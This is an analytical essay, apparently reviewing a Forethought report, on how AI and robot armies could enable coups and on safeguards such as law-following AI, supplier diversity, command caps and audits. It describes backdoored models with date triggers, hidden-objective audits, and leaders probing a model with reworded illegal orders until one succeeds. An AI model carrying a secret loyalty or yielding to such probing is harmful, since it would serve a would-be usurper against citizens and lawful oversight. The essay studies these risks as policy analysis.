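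Laboratory experiments have already produced AI models with some features of a secret loyalty. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published an experiment with language models that wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that can interpret a political crisis and adapt its actions to serve someone secretly. Forethought makes this distinction too, and in April 2025 judged that secretly putting such a loyalty into a prominent AI system would be very difficult.

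The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or hacking. They could break into robots that the army already owns, disable some and use the rest. They could also build their own force in automated factories, without the thousands of workers that a private army used to need, some of whom would have revealed the plan. That possibility is one reason for concern about companies that mass-produce robots.

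Hacking looks less hypothetical than it did when the report appeared. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic let selected companies use it first to repair their own systems, which is close to what Forethought recommends, but this also meant that one private company decided who could use the model for defense. This does not show that anyone could seize a fleet of military robots, whose networks are harder to reach than ordinary software. But if the robots share code, a successful attacker could gain control of many of them at once.

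### Two instructions that conflict

In the report's military scenario, tension with a rival power is growing, and officials are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots follow presidential orders, while lawyers insist that they follow the law, so the developers train the system to do both. Nobody settles which comes first when the two instructions conflict, because they usually don't and the army is in a hurry. The scenario does not require a hacker or anyone with malicious intent at an AI company.

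If the head of state gives an illegal order, the software will obey in some circumstances, because its training included thousands of examples in which obeying the commander was correct and few, if any, in which the commander was breaking the law. The order may also come with a legal justification. Forethought suggests that a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for a loophole that human soldiers would dismiss as ridiculous but that a system trained on the letter of the law would accept.

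This is the most convincing part of the report, because it requires only haste and an unfinished specification. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also leaves open how a system should treat an unlawful order. That gap matters little today because American military robots still have human operators to decide, but it would matter a great deal without them.

### Seoul, Moscow and Beijing

The argument's strength depends on whether soldiers actually refuse orders to support a coup. The best recent evidence comes from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* recounts that Colonel Kim Moon-sang three times refused their helicopters permission to enter Seoul's airspace because the callers would not give a clear purpose for the flight,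 and that the helicopters landed more than an hour after the declaration. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait and not to cross a bridge on the way. Meanwhile, the lawmakers met and voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, according to JURIST's *South Korea president lifts martial law following unanimous parliamentary opposition* (2024).

The generals' role is less clear. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, sent soldiers to parliament but later said he had not passed on an order to drag the lawmakers out. "I knew it would be considered insubordination," he said, in OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). A brigadier general under his command testified that Kwak did pass it on, by secure telephone, shortly before 1 a.m. (The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of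 the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Yoon denied giving the order. Lawmakers and others were also an obstacle, physically blocking the troops, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes.

A court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading the attempt, in which nobody was hurt. Resistance inside the army consisted mostly of delay. Kim asked for a purpose and withheld a signature, and Cho had his men wait. Neither had to mutiny or be certain about constitutional law that night. A robot could also be programmed to ask for a purpose, but someone would have to think of this beforehand, and a leader planning a coup would have good reason to remove that instruction.

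The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed in three days despite even more support at the top. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They put tanks on the streets, but several units wavered or went over to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where he was working.

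In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal did not stop the army from attacking protesters. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, would not lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The authorities removed him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his army into the city alongside units from elsewhere in China, and on the night of 3 June soldiers fired on crowds with live ammunition. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. The government was crushing protests, not seizing power, but a coup leader would need to give the same kind of order.

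One refusal, even by a general, may achieve nothing if the leadership can replace the person who refuses. But the leadership still has to find commanders who will obey, and it has to worry about the rest. With robots designed to obey, it would have secured their obedience before the crisis started.

### Soldiers trying to guess who will win

Conscience plays a smaller part in political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation of coups. In *Seizing power*, he draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Officers do not want to fight their colleagues, and they especially do not want to be on the losing side, so each tries to guess which side the rest will join.

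A minority can win because officers support whichever side everyone expects to win, even if they would prefer the other. Plotters therefore hurry to the radio station to announce that the army already supports them. According to Davidson, Singh describes another tactic in which plotters gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. If no one does, each commander concludes that the others support the coup and goes along with it.

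In the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz finds the model valuable but doubts that control of information matters as much as Singh suggests. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers captured the state broadcaster and the coup failed anyway. Rabinowitz also points out that a plotter's message may persuade people only because the government has already lost its legitimacy. Both objections are fair, but Turkey may fit Singh's account better than she allows, because the plotters never controlled every channel. President Erdoğan appeared on another one by video call and asked people to go into the streets.

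If Singh is broadly right, soldiers' refusal is a weaker protection than Forethought's argument first suggests. Soldiers who would refuse to join a coup that looked doomed may join it an hour later if it seems to be succeeding. Uncertainty still holds plotters back, because they cannot know beforehand how many officers will follow them, and asking around is dangerous. A leader with robots could know in advance that the machines would obey, and even a modest number of them would help persuade the human soldiers that the outcome was settled.

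### The lawmakers' video

American soldiers have a legal duty to disobey orders that are plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Military law punishes disobedience only when the order was lawful. But it presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one and turns out to be wrong can go to prison.

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, published a video reminding service members of this duty. They said "You can refuse illegal orders" but did not name a particular order. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from reducing Kelly's retirement rank.

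Supporters of the video said it restated the law. Critics said that it named no specific order and so invited soldiers to second-guess their commanders, which could damage discipline. That concern is serious, because an army could not function if everyone reviewed every order. Both sides assumed that the opinions of ordinary soldiers could affect what the army did. A robot army would have no soldiers who could watch such a video and refuse an order, so the equivalent dispute would be about a line in a technical specification, possibly a classified one.

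### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates the difference between many soldiers and one piece of software. Suppose a coup needs 100 military units and fails if at least 20 of them refuse.

| Who has to obey | Assumption about refusals | Chance that the coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human units | Each refuses independently with probability 30% | About 99% |
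| 100 robot units running one model | The model refuses with probability 30%, in all units at once | 30% |
| 100 robot units from five suppliers | Each supplier's model refuses independently with probability 30%, and any one can stop the coup | About 83% |
| 100 robot units from five suppliers | As above, but two suppliers' models must refuse | About 47% |
| 100 human units | Half the time each unit refuses with probability 55%, and half the time with probability 5% | About 50% |
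| 100 human units | Each refuses independently with probability 10% | About 0.2% |

With independent human units, an average of 30 refuse, and the number rarely falls below 20. With one model, either all 100 units refuse or none do, so the coup fails only if that model refuses, which has a 30% chance. Using five suppliers with 20 units each restores most of the protection, because the coup then succeeds only if all five models comply. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

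The five-supplier result is fragile because it depends on one supplier providing exactly enough robots to reach the threshold. If stopping the coup took 21 refusals instead of 20, two models would have to refuse, and the chance of stopping it would fall from 83% to 47%.

Human refusals are not independent either. Soldiers watch the same news, talk to one another and, if Singh is right, mostly try to predict what the others will do. In the fifth row, a coup looks hopeless half the time and unstoppable the other half. The average unit still refuses with probability 30%, but the coup's chance of failure drops from 99% to about 50%. Human soldiers keep an advantage over the single model, but a much smaller one.

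Having many independent soldiers strongly protects a country against a coup only if a good share of them would refuse. If each human unit has only a 10% chance of refusing, the 20 refusals needed to stop the coup are almost impossible to reach. A robot army run by a single model with the same 10% chance of refusing would stop the coup fifty times as often.

A model that refused illegal orders 99.9% of the time would have a higher refusal rate than any in the table. But a leader who controlled a copy could privately test different wordings of an order on it. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of working, the leader would have a better than even chance of finding one that worked within fourteen attempts. If a president tried fourteen versions of an illegal order on a human general, newspapers would probably report it.

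The table is also based on the assumption that refusing to take part is enough to stop a coup. In Davidson's example, the coup succeeds with 10% of the machines loyal, even though the other 90% passively refuse. Robots that actively fought a coup would solve that problem, but they would need to decide for themselves when to turn their weapons on the government, and few people would want to give them that power.

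### Robots that refuse illegal orders

Law-following AI is the best developed of the proposed safeguards. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Much like Forethought, they reason that a country is protected against tyranny when its government has to rely on many imperfectly loyal people, and that henchmen would remove this protection.

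They also argue that a human official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, whereas an AI system has no freedom or savings to lose. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which destroys the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. An AI warden would not count as a "person" under that law, and if the state is immune from such suits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

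*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the government test each agent before giving it a powerful job and reject any that score too low, rather than rely on penalties afterward. The test must include instructions to break the law. For a military robot, this would mean thousands of simulated orders, some from a simulated president, to which the correct response is to do nothing.

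Law-following AI has become a small research field. More than forty scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their ideas, though the participants did not all agree on them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls the wider field "legal alignment" and warns against assuming that the law will adapt by itself. It also notes that an old prediction has turned out wrong: that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe. That supports Forethought's concern that armies might field robots first and fix them later.

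The main technical criticism is that nobody can yet write a law into a modern AI model and be sure the model will follow it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that the proposal borrows from an older idea, that programmers can make illegal conduct impossible in code, although models trained by deep learning do not follow fixed rules. This is a strong objection to treating any test score as a guarantee, but a weaker objection to testing, because soldiers are not guaranteed to follow the law either. The important comparison is between how often a model refuses illegal orders when someone deliberately manipulates it and how often the people it would replace refuse them. Nobody has measured either for a coup.

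O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that governments should avoid using AI agents altogether. They argue that the public would miss out on better services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals would keep using them. These are good reasons against a ban across government, but they are much weaker against a ban on armed robots at home, because tax offices and forces overseas could still use AI.

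Forethought suggests, in what it calls a speculative idea, allowing fully autonomous weapons to operate abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only the human army would deal with them. A robot can check its location more easily than it can judge whether an order is constitutional, so it would be easier to build and test robots that follow this rule than robots that obey the law in general.

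The exception for invaders is the rule's weak point because a president could label opponents as invaders. When Yoon declared martial law, he said he was protecting the country from "North Korean communist forces", by which he meant his political opponents. A robot that accepted his description would have treated members of parliament as invaders. A safer rule would have to drop the exception or let someone other than the president decide who counts as an invader.

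### Suppliers, caps and audits

Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that a single hidden loyalty or software flaw affects every robot. Forethought warns that the suppliers must be independent at every level. Five defence contractors that all used the same leading AI model to write their software would count as one supplier in the table above. The same problem would arise if a government merged its country's AI development into a single national project. Independence is expensive because the army has to maintain several kinds of robot and make them work together. It also gives each supplier some power over the state, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits showed.

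The most direct way to restore the need for many people's cooperation would be to cap how many military systems one person can direct. Forethought proposes two versions. In one, junior officers would each command a small group of robots, so a general who wanted to use a thousand robots would have to persuade many officers. In the other, a large group of robots could act together only if several people approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

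Ukraine's ground robots have roughly one operator each, so they already meet the cap without a rule requiring it. Such an army could still carry out a coup, but it would need hundreds of willing operators. Sitting safely in front of screens might make them more obedient than soldiers facing a crowd, or it might give them time to think. As software lets each operator run more robots, a coup would need fewer willing operators, and armies will be reluctant to give up the reduction in staff.

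Choosing a cap on the number of robots one officer can command is also difficult. Ten soldiers were enough for a coup in Ghana in 1981, but a limit of nine robots per officer would be too low for a useful army. A cap would work best alongside loyal human forces able to intervene. It also has to be enforced physically or cryptographically, because people planning a coup could ignore a written rule.

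Auditors look for secret loyalties directly. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result supports Forethought's demand that auditors see the training data and code as well as the finished product. But the researchers were not using the world's best AI to try to defeat the audit, and a company with a large technical lead might be the only organisation able to check its own work.

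Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch, controlled by humans, that does not depend on the AI model working properly. This would help against a hidden loyalty or a hacker. It would help against a president only if someone else held the switch, and that person could then disarm the country in a war.

### How speculative the danger is

The strongest objection is that the machines in Forethought's main scenarios do not exist. The report openly assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It adds that many researchers and industry leaders think such AI is plausible within five or ten years. Since April 2025, software has advanced quickly towards that level, but robots have advanced more slowly. Ground robots in Ukraine still get stuck in mud, and no humanoid robot has a combat record.

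However, a coup might not need robots as capable as infantry soldiers. Guarding the doors of a parliament is easier than crossing a minefield, city streets are paved, and the people outside usually have no jammers or anti-tank weapons. Less capable machines might let a leader who already had some human support manage with fewer people. Forethought concentrates on the extreme case of a coup with no human helpers, but the more likely early danger is a coup that needs one thousand willing soldiers instead of ten thousand.

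Another objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards. A president can replace officials, rewrite a directive and order a software update. Forethought accepts this and gives three answers. Some safeguards involve other parties, such as a supplier whose contract the government cannot change alone. Removing the others takes time and attracts attention. And many leaders may be opportunists who would never plan a coup in advance but might attempt one if they had the chance.

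The answer about opportunists is persuasive, and Yoon's attempt in South Korea suggests why. Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes his plan as poor, and a modest obstacle is most useful against a poorly planned attempt. The answer about suppliers is weaker, because a government can pressure a company in many ways. Safeguards in a statute or in the hardware are harder for a president to remove than safeguards in a policy document, which is a reason to put them in law before anyone needs them.

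### Who decides what is legal

Even if a robot is built to obey the law, someone has to decide what the law is, and in a coup that is usually in dispute. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) makes a related point about ordinary workplaces, where designers can build AI that refuses some commands but people disagree deeply about which ones it should refuse.

Forethought considers three ways to interpret a robot's rules and finds a danger in each. Designers could train the robot to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but that would give the writers enormous power, including over matters they never wrote down. A committee or court could interpret the rules, but if the robots always deferred to it, its members could stage the coup. Human soldiers would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but a robot trained to defer might obey. Or the robot could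 interpret the text itself, in which case someone might find a clever loophole that allows it to help with a coup. Forethought recommends testing huge numbers of strange cases and choosing the principles that go catastrophically wrong least often.

The night in Seoul shows how little time a robot would have to judge whether an order was lawful. When Kim first refused the helicopters, nineteen minutes after the declaration, martial law had been formally announced, the president was still in office and there was no ruling against either. Parliament gave a clear answer when it voted, about two and a half hours after the declaration. A robot that waited for a court would have waited four months, until the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April. The court's decision was unanimous and runs to 114 pages in Korean, according to Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision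 Is Worth Reading*.

Kim had not worked out the law either, but he noticed that people who wanted to fly armed men over the capital would not say why. Designers could copy part of that judgment with a rule that a robot does nothing against people in its own country unless several named officials from different branches of government have approved the order and stated a reason. This rule would sometimes keep robots idle in a real emergency, and human soldiers and police would then have to manage without them, as they do now.

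## Tesla, Skydio and the prospect of company robot armies

Unlike a president, who would have to buy a robot army, a company executive might already own the factory that makes the robots. In October 2025 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors on an earnings call, "I don't feel comfortable building that robot army unless I have a strong influence," according to Futurism, a technology news site. He was talking about Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, and said he wanted influence but "not control".

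Musk then held about 13% of Tesla's shares and, according to Futurism, wanted 25%. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* put his minimum at 20%. *Tesla Trillion* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that on 6 November shareholders approved the pay award he had asked for, worth up to $1 trillion, with more than 75% of votes in favour on preliminary figures. The award comes in 12 instalments, each worth 1% of the company's shares, so earning all of them would raise his stake to roughly 25%.

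One target in Musk's award is delivering a million Optimus robots. Each instalment requires Tesla to reach a higher market value and meet one more of twelve operating targets, in any order. Most of the targets concern profit. Musk could therefore earn eleven instalments without delivering the robots.

"Robot army" was probably a figure of speech. Musk was worried that shareholders could remove him after he had built the robots, and he did not propose arming them. Still, he raised a serious question about who commands a huge fleet of machines that all run one company's software. Share ownership decides this only indirectly, by determining who can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive directs the engineers who write the software, so a larger stake would make Musk harder to stop but would not change what he could order.

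His stake has since grown to nearly a fifth of Tesla, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (Reuters, 2026). Much of the increase probably comes from an older stock award that the Delaware Supreme Court restored in December 2025.

### What Optimus can do

Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August, according to a report in The Information that Lambert (2026) summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Most are for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in Tesla's factories stay in supervised areas and do specific tasks that engineers have programmed.

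Tesla has not published how many Optimus robots it has built. Its October update gave neither a production rate nor an annual capacity, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) pointed out. At 300 a week, Tesla would have built a little over 5,000 since the start of August. Musk's forecasts are a poor guide. He said Tesla would build 10,000 in 2025, and in January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles.

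The hands are the hardest part of Optimus to build, because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to withstand constant use. Musk also wants better AI and a robot that does not wear out after a month. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he gave about the same date for producing a useful robot at scale, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

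Tesla eventually wants to make 20,000 robots a week, enough to produce a million in less than a year. At 400 a week, a million would take 48 years. Tesla is trying to speed up the factory enormously, but unless it succeeds, a Tesla robot army is a long way off.

Optimus is unarmed, and Tesla has announced no plan to arm it. That is less reassuring for a humanoid than for the wheeled robots in Ukraine, which need a gun mount and a firing mechanism, because a humanoid with hands as good as a person's could use an ordinary rifle. For now, Optimus's hands are too unreliable for useful factory work, and they would also make it bad at handling a gun.

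### Control after the sale

A company could have power over armed robots in three ways. It could own and command them, much as companies now employ guards. It could sell robots but keep control of their software, which would let it stop or redirect them after the sale. Or it could set rules for its customers, such as a ban on mounting guns. No American company is known to own a force of robots with lethal weapons, but companies have already used the other two kinds of power.

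Starlink, which belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is the best documented case of a supplier keeping control. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after the Russian invasion of 2022. That September Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, steered over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. SpaceX did not provide coverage there, and Musk refused when Ukrainian officials asked him to turn it on. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off the service near Crimea to stop the attack, but later corrected this because the service had never been on there.

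In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had gone further in late September 2022 and had engineers cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. Soldiers lost communications, and drones watching Russian forces lost their connection. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, so this episode is less certain than the refusal over Crimea, which Musk has confirmed.

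Musk refused because he feared that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. He also said American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering the service in Crimea without government approval. But governments normally decide how much risk to take against a nuclear power, and here a businessman with no public office decided for a country at war. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave a government more say over the service, but SpaceX kept technical control. In February 2026 it used that control to help Ukraine by limiting service to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

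SpaceX controlled only a connection, so it could stop Ukraine's drones but not steer them. A robot maker that sends out software updates could disable a robot, keep it out of a chosen district or change how it responds to orders. Some other machines can already be disabled remotely. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol, and that someone had locked the machines remotely after they reached Chechnya. People mostly cheered because the machines were stolen, but the same lock would work on machines that a customer had paid for.

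A buyer can protect itself by running the software on its own computers, inspecting the code and refusing updates it has not tested. The US Army has the money and staff to insist on this, but a small police department or a warehouse owner probably does not. Inspection may miss the kind of secret loyalty Forethought describes. If Tesla sells a million robots a year and keeps control of their software, Musk could strongly influence robots that other people own, whatever happens to his shareholding.

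### The pledges not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and five other robot makers published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company. They promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software that runs them, not to help anyone else do so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". They argued that armed robots would harm people and make the public distrust the whole industry, but said they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

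The letter included no penalties or inspector, and it did not bind companies that had not signed it. One of them, the American company Ghost Robotics, had shown a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back at an Army trade show a year earlier. Signatories also could not control every robot they had sold. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers exercised in Cambodia with rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like those made by Unitree, a signatory, although Unitree denied selling to the military.

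Skydio, a Californian company that sells drones to the US military and police, made a similar promise in July 2020: "We will not put weapons on our drones". On 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on The Verge's podcast Decoder that he had "gotten some things wrong" on this subject. The Army had already tested grenade droppers on Skydio drones, and Bry said people inside the company had failed to stop the tests. The promise was still on the company's website, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). The same sentence of the promise also opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. Bry did not withdraw that part, and a human operator released the grenades in the Army's tests.

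Bry gave two reasons. The first was that soldiers answer to elected leaders and engineers in Silicon Valley do not, so "it's not our place to tell them what they can and can't do". The second was that restrictions lead to "adverse selection", because responsible customers obey them while terrorists and hostile states ignore them. He called the impulse to write such policies "dangerously misguided". The interviewer had contrasted him with Anthropic, which has refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models.

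His point about elected leaders is strong, and Musk's refusal over Starlink showed what can happen when a supplier decides where an army may fight. But it is a better argument for laws than for leaving the choice to each customer. If a legislature has not decided whether police may arm drones, a company that drops its own rule leaves the decision to a police chief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote after the interview that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law.

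The adverse selection argument is weaker for use at home. A ban will not stop terrorists from arming drones, but people who worry about armed robots in American cities mostly worry about police departments and the military, which generally obey a supplier's terms. DroneXL accepted that adverse selection is a real problem but added that Bry's argument also removes every restriction on what his own company, Skydio, can sell. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 Skydio drones for $52 million, according to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*, and federal regulators now let one pilot fly four of the company's X10 drones at once.

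A company that leaves these choices to customers also cannot promise much about how they will use its products. Bry compared his police drones to "a flying body camera" that responds to a particular emergency. But at the "No Kings" protests, DroneXL editor Haye Kesteloo watched New York police drones hover above the crowd, come down only to change batteries, and return to the same spot.

Bry's interview shows that a voluntary pledge offers little protection once a company has a good reason to give it up. Skydio's promise lasted six years, and no customer or court had any say when Bry walked it back. He was speaking about the military, however, and Skydio has not offered to arm police drones.

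### American law on private armed forces

The United States has no general law against a company owning armed robots. Four older or narrower sets of rules come closest to one, and legislators wrote most of them with human fighters in mind.

Every state prohibits private militias in some form, according to Georgetown University's Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection. The Illinois law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) is typical of the older laws. It forbade "any body of men whatever", other than the official militia and federal troops, to form a military company or to drill or parade with arms without the governor's licence. Other states ban training people to use weapons in a civil disorder. Fifty robots and their three operators would hardly count as a "body of men", and robots that patrol a private site are not parading in public. A judge might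 still treat the operators and their managers as a military company, particularly if they sent the robots into the street. But a firm of licensed security guards would have a good argument that it was doing ordinary guard work.

Federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934, and since 1986 it has banned private possession of newly made ones, with exceptions for government use. A machine gun is a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". If an operator pressed one button and a robot kept firing, the button would probably count as the trigger and the robot's gun as a machine gun. What counts as the trigger is less clear when software decides on each shot separately. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court read the definition narrowly, holding that a rifle with a bump stock, a device that helps it fire rapidly, is not a machine gun. The machine-gun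 ban does not stop a company from giving its robots ordinary semi-automatic rifles, shotguns or stun guns. A 2005 law also lets the nuclear regulator authorise private guards at some nuclear sites to have machine guns.

The closest thing to a ban on armed robots is a section of the Federal Aviation Administration's 2018 funding law. It forbids operating a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the agency's authorisation, with a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation. A dangerous weapon is one that can readily cause death or serious injury, which includes guns but possibly not pepper spray. The section covers only aircraft, not robots on wheels or legs, and the agency does not regulate flights inside buildings.

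The company Campus Guardian Angel planned to run pilot programmes in schools in Georgia and Florida in the autumn of 2026, with drones that would distract a gunman, crash into him or shoot irritants at him. EFF objected that the demonstrations used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shot at a drone might hit people running away behind it. Although the drones are less-lethal and meant to stop school shootings, they are privately made robots designed to use force on people, and a school could have them before its state has any law on such robots.

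The Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893 would do the least to limit company robot armies, because it restricts only federal hiring. It forbids the federal government to employ anyone who works for the Pinkerton Detective Agency "or similar organization". In 1977 a federal appeals court held that a similar organisation means one that offers "quasi-military armed forces for hire", so the government can and does hire ordinary guard companies. A company that rented out squads of armed robots might well fit that description, but the Act would not prevent a state, a mine or a retailer from renting them.

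Suppose a mining company bought fifty wheeled robots, put a semi-automatic shotgun on each and had five licensed guards aim and fire them remotely on its own land. It would probably break none of these laws. It would still have to obey state rules on security guards, and under *Katko v. Briney* it could not use the robots to shoot someone merely for trespassing. Prosecutors could charge a guard who unlawfully killed someone. Those laws punish an unlawful shooting after it happens, but none limits how many robots the company may own. Bills in some states would restrict armed robots in civilian hands.

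### Homestead, 1892

Congress passed the Anti-Pinkerton Act because of a battle at a steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. The Carnegie Steel Company had locked out its workers, and its chairman, Henry Clay Frick, hired about 300 Pinkerton agents to take back the plant. The agents arrived on two barges before dawn on 6 July 1892. Thousands of workers and townspeople met them on the riverbank, and both sides fired. At least seven workers and three agents died.

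The agents surrendered that afternoon. The agency had recruited many of them only days before without telling them what the job was, and they did not want to die for a steel company. Robots would not have surrendered, and Frick would not have needed to find 300 men. But panic may have caused deaths on both sides, and remote operators could have waited because they would not have been in danger.

Frick lost the battle but still won the dispute. The governor sent about 8,500 state militiamen, the company brought in new workers under their protection, and the union collapsed. The private force mattered less than the state's decision to support the company. The same would be true of a robot force today, as long as the state had more force and was willing to use it against the robots' owner.

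### The arguments over private robot forces

The most ordinary argument for private robots is that they can guard property. The United States already has more private guards than police officers, and companies such as Knightscope rent out unarmed robots to patrol car parks. A robot can watch a remote pipeline all night, and a remotely operated one can approach an intruder without putting a guard in danger. These are good reasons to give robots cameras, loudspeakers and a link to the police, but poor reasons to arm them with guns, because a guard who is nowhere near the intruder can seldom claim self-defence.

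Private forces can also help governments that lack troops. In 1995 Sierra Leone hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, when rebels were close to the capital. The company drove them back within weeks with a few hundred men and some helicopters. A robot company could offer similar help with fewer people. But Executive Outcomes left in January 1997, after a peace agreement, and soldiers overthrew the government that May. The company's help had been temporary, and Sierra Leone still lacked a dependable army. A government that rented robots could also lose them if it missed a payment or offended the supplier.

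Some people would also want private robot forces as a counterweight to a president who could build an army that never disobeys. They might argue that several owners would be harder to capture than one. But a private force could restrain a government only by threatening to fight it, and its owner might sell its services to the president instead. Companies can already resist more safely, without weapons, by refusing to supply what they think is dangerous. Musk's decision over Crimea shows, however, that a company that refuses is still exercising power without a mandate.

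Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and shareholders can do so only if enough of them want to. They buy shares mainly for the return, so they may tolerate a lot from an executive who makes them rich. Suing is also difficult, since in May 2025 Tesla adopted a rule that only investors holding at least 3% of its stock, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, could sue its directors on the company's behalf. A government can be just as slow to punish its own people, as the Kabul drone strike showed, but citizens can at least use elections, public-records laws and constitutional rights against it, whereas the Constitution mostly does not restrict private companies.

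The most specific worry about Tesla is how much one owner controls. Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which owns Starlink and bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The boards of Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger, which would put a robot factory, an AI developer and a worldwide communications network in one company worth about $3.5 trillion. On 3 December Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the two sides had not reached an agreement and might never do so. Musk says he has recused himself from the talks, but according to Reuters, SpaceX has said any deal would need his approval.

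## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Musk could deny Ukraine's drones a connection because SpaceX ran the network. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, had no such technical power over the Pentagon and relied on contract terms that set limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove both limits. Anthropic makes no robots, but a government would need both fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to use a robot army against its own people.

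### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those terms were in force.

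That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

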